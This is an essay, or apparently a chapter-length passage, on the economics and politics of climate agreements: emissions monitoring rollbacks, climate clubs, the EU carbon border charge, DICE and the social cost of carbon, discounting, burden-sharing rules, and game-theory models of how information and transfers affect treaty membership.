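When monitoring threatens people's income or plans, they have a reason to attack it. The United States has one of the most detailed reporting systems in the world. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers send their figures each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has used them to compile the national inventory.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end this duty permanently for 46 kinds of source and to suspend it until 2034 for most oil and gas operations. The agency then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October 2026 while it considered the rest of the plan (Federal Register, 2026). The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) had asked for the delay, as it notes in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*.

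Many oil and gas companies publicly urged the EPA to keep the reporting programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) uses documents released under freedom of information law to show that the industry was also pressing the agency to weaken a revised method for counting methane. One consultant had predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times under the new method. Another later put the increase at roughly 16%. An analyst at a private trade meeting called the rule a "major PR headache".

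Companies had money at stake as well as their reputations. In 2022 Congress created a charge on excess methane from large oil and gas facilities, which was due to reach $1,500 a tonne for emissions in 2026. At that rate, a company whose reported excess rose by 10,000 tonnes would have owed another $15 million. Congress later voided the rule that put the charge into effect, according to EPA's list of reporting rules, and then postponed the charge until 2034. More accurate measurement would have made the penalty larger, so companies had a reason to fight both the measurement and the charge.

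President Trump's 2026 budget request contained no money for the Orbiting Carbon Observatories. NASA said this was to align "with the President's agenda and budget priorities", according to Newsday. OPB's *Why a NASA satellite that scientists and farmers rely on may be* (2025) reports that NASA staff drew up plans that included burning up the free-flying satellite in the atmosphere, even though Congress had funded the missions through September 2025. NASA also looked for outside operators, and in August 2026 it chose the California Institute of Technology (Caltech, 2026).

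Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting*, reports that the planned next generation of US weather satellites has been cut from six satellites to four, and from five kinds of instrument to two. The change saves $6.6 billion, but CNN reported that part of the motive was to limit the satellites' use in climate research.

Other governments and private groups run their own satellites, so no single country can stop the monitoring of large leaks. A government can still withhold data that only it holds. In April 2025 the United States missed the UN deadline for submitting its yearly emissions inventory. The EPA had already prepared it, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

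Europe still monitors emissions but is hesitating to act on the results. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying methane reporting rules for oil and gas companies by one year and said that countries could suspend the penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay. Supporters cited the energy crisis that followed the war in Iran, although Colman and colleagues report that the Commission itself saw no risk to energy security or affordability in the rules.

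### Climate clubs

If the missing element is a penalty, governments could add one through trade. The best-known proposal is *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus. Members would all adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with non-members.

The tariff changes the incentive in the example of the ten identical countries, where each is $4 billion better off not cutting its emissions. If nine form a club and their tariffs cost the tenth $5 billion, the tenth is $1 billion better off joining. But a smaller club imposes a smaller penalty. If each member's tariff does the same damage, seven members can cost an outsider only $3.9 billion, so the club needs at least eight, who can cost it $4.4 billion. A club like this therefore has to start with members that account for most of the world's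 trade.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10% on regions outside the club. With no tariff, no substantial club held together. At a carbon price of $25, nearly every region joined when the tariff was a few percent. At $100, many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because paying it was cheaper for them than cutting their emissions that far.

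The model makes two large assumptions, that countries first change trade law to permit the tariffs and that outsiders do not retaliate. A government that wanted to avoid a carbon price could threaten a trade war, and the club's members would then have to decide whether protecting the climate was worth the lost exports.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. Since January 2026 it has put a charge on the emissions from making imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge per tonne of CO2 follows the price European producers pay for emission permits. At €80 a tonne, an importer would owe €160 for steel whose production released two tonnes of CO2, once the charge applies in full in 2034. Importers pay much less at first, because European producers still receive many of their permits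 free.

The charge gives exporters a reason to monitor their emissions. A foreign steelworks that supplies verified data pays for its actual emissions rather than a default figure, which the EU deliberately sets high. The EU also deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so a foreign government can tax its own industry and keep the revenue. Partly for this reason, Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market.

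The charge puts limited pressure on other countries because it covers only a few goods, and only when they cross the EU's border. A country can therefore send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff because he found that charges on the carbon in traded goods were too small to persuade many countries to join.

The charge is small but has caused serious disputes. India objects that it makes poorer countries pay a rich country's carbon price, contrary to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. China calls it a unilateral trade barrier, and Russia filed a complaint about it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, as part of a wider deal on tariffs, the EU promised the United States to work on "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge. At the Belém conference in November, developing countries secured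 a series of formal talks on such trade measures.

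## Economic models of climate change, and why they did not settle who should pay

The C-ROADS simulator left out the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of warming if emissions are not cut. Economists estimate both with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, emissions, warming and damage to compare policies. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. He won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

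### How DICE works

DICE treats the world as a single economy with a single product and moves forward in steps of five years. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. Each step goes round the same loop:

1. Workers, machines and technology produce the world's output.
2. Producing it releases CO2. Without climate policy, each $1,000 of output in 2020 would have released about 0.29 tonnes, and this amount falls by 1.5% a year at first. Governments can cut emissions further, at a cost.
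3. The oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of the CO2 as total emissions mount up, so more of it stays in the air.
4. The CO2 gradually warms the planet.
5. The warming destroys some output, which leaves less to consume and less to invest in the next step.

The damage in the last step comes from a one-line formula. If T is the warming in °C since 1765, then

share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

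In the model, warming of 2°C reduces output by 1.4%, 3°C by 3.1% and 4.5°C by 7.0%. Of the 3.1% loss at 3°C, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of damage, 1 comes from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 is the modellers' judgement about what the studies miss. Most of the damage studies leave out extreme weather, the loss of species and social unrest.

The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the size of the cut. In the DICE model, halving the world's emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and eliminating them would have cost 11%. The model calculates the path of cuts that makes people best off in total, counting every generation. On that path the world warms by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies.

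In today's value, the best path makes the world $120 trillion richer than current policies do, and staying below 2°C makes it $107 trillion richer. The difference is about 0.2% of the total, so a modest change in the assumptions can reverse the ranking. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* used a damage curve based on past economic growth in an older version of DICE and found that the Paris goal was the best policy.

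All of DICE's scenarios assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus call "highly optimistic". DICE can therefore estimate what a worldwide agreement would be worth, but it assumes that governments have already made one.

### A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years

Most of the cost of cutting emissions comes early and most of the benefit comes late, so the results depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model marks down future gains and losses. Economists usually build it up with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

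discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × growth)

Pure time preference is how much less a person's welfare counts just because they live later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. The elasticity is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

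In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. *Debating Climate Economics* recounts that Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start, blamed this conclusion on "an extreme assumption about discounting". The table compares Stern's values with those Nordhaus used at the time.

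| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity | 1 | 2 |
| Growth | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

Stern would spend 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage, even if they agreed on how much damage there would be.

Growth is the only one of the three inputs that is plainly a forecast. If better data persuaded both men to expect 2% growth, Stern's discount rate would rise to 2.1% and he would value the damage at $125 billion, still 26 times Nordhaus's figure. If they settled on 1.3% instead, Nordhaus's rate would fall to 4.1% and his figure would rise to $18 billion, a fourteenth of Stern's.

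The rest of the gap is partly ethical. Stern held that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, and he discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose his values so that his model would match actual returns on investment. He argued that if other investments pay 5.5%, society could leave its descendants better off by making those investments instead of expensive early cuts in emissions.

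Data can help with Nordhaus's approach, since anyone can look up returns, but someone still has to choose which returns matter. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a safe return of 2% a year and a premium of 5% for the risk of investing in the economy as a whole. They assume that climate investments carry half of that risk, so their rate is 2 + (0.5 × 5) = 4.5%. They admit that the evidence for the one-half is thin. More research could improve that evidence, but research on markets cannot show whether market returns should decide how much to spend on people who have not been born and cannot trade in those markets.

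Even so, economists have moved closer together. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), and more than three-quarters of them found a discount rate of 2% acceptable.

### From $18 a tonne to more than $1,200

The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Modellers calculate it by running a model twice, the second time with extra CO2, and comparing the damage in each future year. They then discount the differences, add them up and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

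Estimates of the social cost of CO2 have risen substantially. In a draft of their paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) reran the 1992 version of DICE and got $18 a tonne. The final 2024 paper gives $66 for emissions in 2020. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, used a newer model, GIVE, and got $185, with a range of $44 to $413.

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a central figure of $190. The agency averaged the results of three methods of estimating damage, and warned that the total was probably too low because it counted every omitted kind of damage as zero. The table compares EPA's figures for 2020, listed in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, with those from DICE.

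| Discount rate | DICE | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | |
| 3% | $87 | |
| 2.5% | | $120 |
| 2% | $176 | $190 |
| 1.5% | | $340 |
| 1% | $485 | |

At a discount rate of 2%, the DICE, GIVE and EPA estimates of the cost of carbon are within $14 of one another, which Barrage and Nordhaus call surprising. This is some evidence that modelling narrowed the disagreement, but it is weakened because one of EPA's three methods comes from GIVE, so those two estimates are not independent. DICE also reached this level only after its damage estimate was almost doubled. Another of EPA's methods rests on a literature review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. When Barrage and Nordhaus tried a damage figure from that review in DICE, the cost of carbon rose from $66 to $124.

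A new method then widened the range of estimates again. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a country's economy does worse in years when that country is unusually hot. They compared countries within the same year, which removes any effect that hits all of them at once. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at years when the whole planet was unusually hot, for instance because of El Niño, and tracked world output afterwards. They estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20%, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier studies. When they used local temperatures in their own model, the social cost of carbon fell to $149 a tonne.

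The new estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. It rose from $1,056 in the first version to $1,367 in the November 2024 version. The planet has only one average temperature a year, so even a long record includes few unusually hot years. Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, accept that local studies may miss worldwide shocks, but object that a single global figure hides how much the damage varies by region. Their institute is keeping its local methods. They also urge caution about high estimates in general, because *Nature* has retracted a prominent 2024 paper whose global result was sensitive to an error in the data for Uzbekistan.

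If Bilal and Känzig are right, the free-riding problem changes, because a country would gain by cutting emissions even if the others did nothing. They cite an average cost of $80 for each tonne of CO2 that American climate policies prevent. In a world of ten identical countries, each would bear $15 of the harm from a tonne at the conventional figure and $120 at theirs, which is more than the cost of preventing it. They conclude that the United States would gain by cutting emissions even if it acted alone, but its government has done the opposite since their first draft appeared.

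### What American governments did with the number

Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, traces the official use of the social cost of carbon to a federal appeals court ruling that agencies had to count the harm from emissions. Since 2008 the EPA has used that estimate to weigh the benefits of a proposed rule against its costs, so a higher estimate justifies a stricter rule.

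Under President Obama, a group of government agencies estimated the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at the equivalent of about $51 in 2020 dollars. The first Trump administration replaced that estimate with $1 to $7. The Biden administration returned to $51, and EPA then raised it to $190, according to *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024).

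Trump's officials lowered the estimate from $51 to between $1 and $7 by counting only harm inside the United States and adding a discount rate of 7% to the usual 3%, not because of any discovery about the climate. At 3%, counting only domestic harm removed about six-sevenths of the value. Their critics could point out that CO2 harms everyone wherever it comes from, and that other countries might copy the American approach. But a government that counts only its own losses makes the same calculation as each of the ten identical countries, and it cannot use a climate model to determine whether foreigners' losses should count.

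On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the interagency group that had produced the $51 figure. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it.

In 2026 EPA went further and began repealing the rules themselves. It repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In September it revoked the limits for power plants, arguing that their emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution, as Gross (2026) reports in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, add that the agency now proposes to find that it has no authority over those emissions. Their organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, is suing.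 EPA had published its $190 estimate in its analysis for a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas production. In late October the administration announced that it would rescind that rule too, according to Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*.

### Pindyck's objection

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks the models deserve little of the authority governments have given them. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he called them "close to useless" for analysing policy and argued that their precise-looking answers hide how little anyone knows. He objected that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, that the damage formulas have no real theory or data behind them, and that the models reveal almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe, which may be the best reason to act.

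The damage formula in DICE supports some of this. Nobody has observed an economy in a world 6°C warmer. The formula squares the temperature increase, which gives a loss of 12.5% of output at 6°C. Cubing it instead, with the same loss at 3°C, would give 25%. Barrage and Nordhaus put what they call a "warning label" on the formula for warming above 4°C, and say the formula does not reflect fears about thresholds. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) goes further than Pindyck and argues that the structure of DICE prevents the economy from collapsing, however large the damage.

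The modellers reply that a simple model is meant to compare choices consistently, not to replicate the world. They have also become more open about uncertainty. EPA ran its models many times with different inputs and published the spread of results. The most practical defence is that regulators have to decide anyway. An agency that refuses to put a value on emissions until the science is settled in effect values them at zero, a figure almost no economist would defend.

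Pindyck criticises the models, but he does not want regulators to set the social cost of carbon at zero. In 2019 he published an alternative estimate based on a survey that asked experts how likely very large losses were and how much emissions would have to fall to avoid them. After dropping extreme answers and keeping only the most confident experts, he got roughly $80 to $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide. This is similar to the models' estimates, though the experts may have had those models in mind when they answered.

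I would side with the modellers on using their estimates to write a national rule, since a rough number with an honest range is better than none. The estimates are harder to use in treaty talks, because a negotiator who dislikes the answer can get a different one by choosing another defensible discount rate or damage formula.

### Paying later for carbon removal

Larger integrated assessment models, which represent power stations, fuels and farmland in detail, produce the emissions paths in the IPCC's reports. Many of these paths let emissions exceed the limit and then remove CO2 from the air later in the century, often by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2. In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of the 116 paths in the IPCC's 2014 report that were likely to stay below 2°C relied on at some point removing more CO2 than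 the world emitted.

Discounting helps to explain why. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $100 today, and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $500. At a discount rate of 5%, the later removal costs $44 in today's money, so the cheapest path in a model is to wait and remove the tonne later. At Stern's 1.4%, it costs $250, so preventing the emissions now is cheaper. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this in a full model in 2019. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% reduced the overshoot of the carbon budget from 46% to 16%.

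Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called the reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). If the technology fails, people who had no part in the decision will have to live with the warming. The gamble still looks poor, because a 2024 assessment found that methods other than planting trees and managing land removed only about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the world emits 40 billion.

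The modellers reply that governments had asked how to limit warming to 2°C after years of delay, and that they answered the question without recommending the delay. The IPCC's 2018 report also included a path that used far less energy and needed no carbon-removal technology. Governments were already waiting in the 1990s, before the models relied on removal, so it is hard to prove that the removal assumptions caused any government to wait. But the assumptions made it easier for governments to adopt the Paris goal alongside pledges that fell well short of it.

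DICE relies much less on carbon removal. It allows the world to remove more carbon than it emits only after 2120, and it caps net removal at a tenth of what emissions would otherwise have been. With these limits, Barrage and Nordhaus find the 1.5°C goal infeasible, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years.

### Dividing the bill

A model that minimises the world's costs puts emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, usually by giving every country the same carbon price. If closing a coal plant in India cuts emissions more cheaply than replacing a gas boiler in Germany, the least-cost plan is to close the plant, but the model does not determine whether Indians or Germans should pay for it.

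Models that divide the world into regions cannot avoid the question of who should pay. If a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, maximising total welfare in such a model means moving money from rich countries to poor ones until incomes are equal, whatever happens to the climate. Nordhaus and Zili Yang prevented this in RICE, the regional version of DICE, by giving more weight to the welfare of richer regions, so that a dollar counted the same everywhere.

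The weights in RICE kept the climate model from becoming a plan for redistributing the world's income, and Barrage and Nordhaus say that their approach does not endorse the present distribution. But the weights are hard to reconcile with the discounting. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 2, a dollar matters 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Nordhaus used this principle to discount the losses of richer future generations, while the weights removed it from comparisons between rich and poor countries today.

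Governments have proposed several rules for sharing the effort more fairly. Suppose the world has to halve its CO2 emissions, from 40 billion to 20 billion tonnes a year. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year. It has 4% of the world's people and 26% of its income, and has produced 20% of its emissions since 1850. India emits about 3 billion tonnes a year. It has 18% of the people and 4% of the income, and has produced 3.4% of the emissions since 1850.

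| Rule | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Every country cuts by the same percentage | Cuts 2.5 billion tonnes (50%) | Cuts 1.5 billion (50%) |
| Equal emissions per person | Cuts 4.2 billion (84%) | May add 0.6 billion (20%) |
| Historical responsibility: cuts in proportion to past emissions | Cuts 4.0 billion (80%) | Cuts 0.7 billion (23%) |
| Ability to pay: cuts in proportion to income | Cuts 5.2 billion (104%) | Cuts 0.8 billion (27%) |

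Under the last rule, the United States would have to eliminate its own emissions and then pay for cuts abroad. But that result depends on how one measures income. If one adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the American share of world income is about 15% and India's about 8%, so the United States would have to cut its emissions by 60% and India by 53%.

The science and the global goal are the same in every row of the table. Better data would change the percentages slightly, but would not show which rule is fair. If each country picks the rule that is easiest on itself, the United States cuts 2.5 billion tonnes and India adds 0.6 billion. Their net cut is 1.9 billion tonnes, about half of what the most lenient single rule requires of the pair.

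Governments have tried to settle one of these rules with modelling. In 1997 Brazil proposed dividing Kyoto's cuts among developed countries according to how much each had contributed to warming. Negotiators instead set the Kyoto targets by bargaining and referred the proposal for further study. Researchers from several countries spent years calculating each country's contribution and how it changed with the starting date and the gases counted. Governments never adopted the rule. Under the Paris Agreement, each country explains in its own pledge why it considers its contribution fair.

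## How new information changes a country's reason to join a treaty

Countries can join the Paris Agreement without giving up much, because each sets its own target. Joining a treaty that required deep emissions cuts would be a harder choice. Each government would compare how it would fare inside the treaty and outside it. New information about the climate can change either estimate, so some kinds of information make a country more willing to join and others less.

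### When a treaty holds together

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or remain in one. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, which means that each member prefers to stay in although no higher authority can compel it. Economists usually test for this with two conditions that Scott Barrett applied to environmental treaties in 1994, and which Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, restate:

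- Internal stability: no member would be better off leaving.
- External stability: no outsider would be better off joining.

Each country makes this comparison assuming that the others' membership won't change, but the remaining members may change how much they cut emissions after a country leaves.

A treaty among the ten identical countries is not internally stable if the other nine would carry on after one left, because the country that left would gain $9 billion instead of $5 billion.

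*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of models of these agreements and reports that typically only two or three countries join unless something else rewards them for it. In one common type of model, the number never exceeds four, however many countries there are.

The Paris Agreement's nearly 200 members do not refute the models that predict small treaties, because those models assume that members cut emissions as much as is best for the group, which Paris does not require. Economists have found that a treaty can attract more members by requiring less of each. In some newer models, where countries keep renegotiating, larger treaties can also form and still achieve something, so small treaties are not inevitable.

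### Three countries behind a veil

Kolstad and Ulph describe a disagreement about when countries should negotiate. The political scientist Oran Young argued that agreement is easier before countries know who will win and lose. Supporters of this view call it the "veil of uncertainty", a term from a 1985 book by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. The economist Richard Cooper thought that countries would agree only after most of the uncertainty had gone.

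In 1998 the economists Na and Shin built a model with three countries in which the veil helps. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, later extended it. In a simple version, each country's payoff is

b × (total cuts by all three countries) − (own cut)² / 2

Here b is what a country gains from each unit of emissions that anyone cuts. The squared term makes each further unit more expensive to cut than the one before.

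A country outside a treaty cuts emissions until the last unit cut costs as much as it is worth to that country, so its cut equals its own b. Members cut until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all members together, so each member's cut equals the sum of the members' b values.

Suppose everyone knows that the three values of b are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country has which. Each country's expected b is then 2.

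| Treaty | Each member cuts | Each outsider cuts | Total cuts | Member's expected payoff | Outsider's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 | 6 | | 10 |
| Two countries | 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| All three | 6 | | 18 | 18 | |

Each member of the full treaty expects to gain 18, and would expect the same if it left and the other two kept the treaty. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that a country joins when it is indifferent, so all three join. Together they cut 18 units and gain 54, compared with cutting 6 units and gaining 30 without a treaty.

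Now suppose that scientists work out each country's b before the countries decide whether to join. Call the countries A, B and C.

| Country | b | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff in the full treaty | Payoff if it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Total | | 29 | 54 | 51 |

Country A now refuses to join, since the full treaty leaves it with nothing. No two countries will form a treaty either. B would get 9.5 in a treaty with C, but it gets 10 with no treaty. A would get 2 in a treaty with C or 4.5 with B, but it gets 5.5 with no treaty. The three countries end up cutting 6 units and gaining 29 because they all believed an accurate forecast.

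The result of 29 is slightly worse than the 30 the countries would get with no treaty and no forecast. They cut a total of 6 units in both cases, but with the forecast they cut 1, 2 and 3 units instead of 2 each, which costs more than cutting evenly.

Ignorance helps only if countries stay in the treaty after they learn their b values. Suppose they sign the full treaty while uninformed and learn the values a year later. Country A discovers that it is getting 0 and could get 10.5 by leaving. If A leaves, B would rather have no treaty than stay in one with only C, so the treaty ends. The treaty therefore lasts only if A cannot leave or would face a penalty of at least 10.5 for leaving.

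Grabisch and colleagues cite Canada's exit from Kyoto and the United States' exit from Paris as a reason to study a charge on leaving a treaty. In their example, such a charge can increase the number of countries in a stable treaty.

Countries in the model would join if they had to decide before learning their b values and could not change their decision later. Each would expect 18 from joining and 17 from staying out (a third of the 51 in the table). Real governments rarely know so little about their own interests. In 1992, oil exporters already knew that they depended on selling oil, and low-lying island states knew that they were exposed to rising seas.

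Even in theory, the veil achieves much less when there are more countries. Kolstad and Ulph call Na and Shin's full treaty an artifact of having only three countries. In Finus and Pintassilgo's extension, three countries sign behind the veil whether the world has four countries or 200. If the countries learn their b values first, only the two with the highest values sign, so the veil adds one member.

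### Learning how large the harm is

In the example, scientists discovered who gains most from cutting emissions, but they could instead discover how much everyone gains. Finus and Pintassilgo analyze the two cases separately and get opposite results.

Suppose the three countries always have the same b, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Without more information, they again expect 2, all three sign, each cuts 6 units, and their expected total payoff is 54. If they learn the true value first, all three still sign, because no country finds that its b is lower than the others'. They then cut 3 units each if b is 1, for a total payoff of 13.5, or 9 units each if b is 3, for a total of 121.5. The average is 67.5, so learning b first raises their expected total payoff by 13.5.

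Kolstad and Ulph also study harm that is the same for everyone, but in their model a country either cuts its emissions or does not, as in the example of the ten identical countries. Suppose a cut still costs $5 billion, but nobody knows whether it spares each country $0.75 billion of damage or $2.25 billion. The two are equally likely, so the average is $1.5 billion.

Treaty members will cut emissions only if there are enough of them for each cut to save the group more than it costs. If a cut costs $5 billion and prevents $1.5 billion of damage to each member, three members would save only $4.5 billion per cut, so a treaty needs four. A fifth country has no reason to join, because the four will cut anyway. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then stop cutting.

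| What countries know when they decide | Countries that sign | Gain for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 4 | $40 billion |
| The damage prevented is low | 7 | $17.5 billion |
| The damage prevented is high | 3 | $52.5 billion |
| Average of low and high | 5 | $35 billion |

Learning whether the damage is high or low raises the average number of signatories from four to five but lowers the average gain from $40 billion to $35 billion, so the number of signatories is a misleading measure of whether the forecast helped. When the damage is high, three countries are enough to make cutting worthwhile for the group, so only three sign, even though that is when each further cut would do the most good. More countries sign when the damage is low, but their cuts matter less.

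The outcome can be worse if the ten countries have to join before they learn whether the damage is high or low, but decide afterwards whether to cut emissions. In that case, three sign. They cut if the damage is high and do nothing if it is low, for an average gain of about $26 billion. In Na and Shin's setting, by contrast, committing before learning preserved the treaty.

Whether learning about the common harm helps depends on how a modeller describes the choice. Governments can choose how far to cut emissions, as in Finus and Pintassilgo's model, so its more hopeful result is more relevant. Kolstad and Ulph describe their own analysis as "extremely simple". All these models treat governments as indifferent to risk, but a strong dislike of risk can make it better to learn first.

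*The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) concludes that the conditions under which the veil of uncertainty helps are "rather the exception than the rule". That seems right, and this literature does not make a case for doing less research. Information cannot make a government acting alone worse off, because it can ignore any forecast it has no use for. But when several governments are involved, new information can leave them worse off, because each is affected by how the others respond to it.

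### Paying the loser to stay in

Country A refused the informed treaty because it got nothing from it, even though the treaty produced large gains overall. A transfer, which is a payment from those who gain by an agreement to those who would lose by it, can solve this. To stay in, A needs at least 10.5, B needs 18 and C needs 22.5. These add up to 51, which is less than the 54 the full treaty produces. If C pays 11.5 to A and 1 to B, then A ends up with 11.5, B with 19 and C with 23.5, and each is better off than if it left.

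Finus and Pintassilgo generalise this into a rule that some set of transfers can hold a treaty together if the treaty's total payoff is at least as large as the sum of what each member would get by leaving. But with four to eight countries, transfers support treaties of only three members. Membership starts to grow at nine countries, and with ten or more, the world is better off learning who gains most than not knowing, as long as there are transfers. The more countries differ, the more they save by sharing the work evenly, and transfers let them divide that saving.

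Transfers matter in the same way when countries are unsure which of them can cut emissions cheaply. Once they know, treaty members can make more of the cuts where they cost least and compensate the countries that make them. With transfers, this information improves the result regardless of how many countries there are.

Countries at the climate talks argue about climate finance, the payments rich countries make to poor ones. At the 2024 conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, governments promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035 to help developing countries build clean energy systems. Vulnerable countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, according to the University of Southern California article *UN climate negotiations end on shaky geopolitical ground*.

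These payments only partly resemble the transfers in the models. In the example, C pays because it suffers most from emissions, and A receives money because it suffers least. By this logic, a low-lying island state would pay a cold country that exports gas. Developing countries base their claim on the principles behind the burden-sharing rules, mainly historical responsibility and the ability to pay, which imply nearly the opposite payments. A payment that would stabilise a treaty can therefore seem unjust to most people.

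In the models, a transfer also depends on taking part, so Country A gets its 11.5 only if it makes the cuts. The Baku promise did not require recipients to accept binding limits, and the same conference put off its debate on how to carry out the 2023 call to move away from fossil fuels. Governments argued about the money and the cuts separately, so the money led to few cuts.

Even a well-designed transfer can fail in bargaining. The three countries have a surplus of only 3 to divide, so if A insists that it needs 14 to stay in, the demands add up to 54.5 and the treaty looks impossible. C cannot easily tell whether A is bluffing. Better models of each country's costs might help by making exaggeration easier to expose, but A could dispute the models' assumptions, as governments have disputed the social cost of carbon.

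The recipient must also believe that the money will come. In 2009 developed countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, but according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they first reached that amount in 2022. Governments still disagree about what should count, because much of the money is in loans. A country that closes its coal mines in exchange for 20 years of payments risks losing that money whenever the paying country holds an election.

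### A threshold that everyone can see

Some information can make countries want to cut emissions without any payment or penalty. Suppose scientists knew the exact level of emissions that would trigger a catastrophe, and that avoiding it was well worth the cost. Then "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett put it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, because if every other country did its share, one country's failure would bring on the disaster for everyone, including itself.

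In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played a game in groups of ten for real money and did not know that it was about the climate.

Each player started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips that stood for emissions cuts. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but these pledges were not binding.

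With a known threshold of 150 chips, the sensible plan is for each player to buy 15. If everyone does, each player pays €6, earns €7.50 from the group's chips and ends with €32.50. Nobody gains by cheating on this plan. If one player buys none while the others buy 15 each, the total falls to 135, the catastrophe happens and that player ends with €22.75.

An unknown threshold brings back the incentive to free-ride. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The group does best by buying all 200 chips and removing the danger. But the last chip costs its buyer €1 and gives them only €0.20 of value, made up of a €0.05 return and €0.15 from lowering the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point. Most of the benefit goes to the other nine players.

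| What the players knew | Average chips bought | Games in which the group avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

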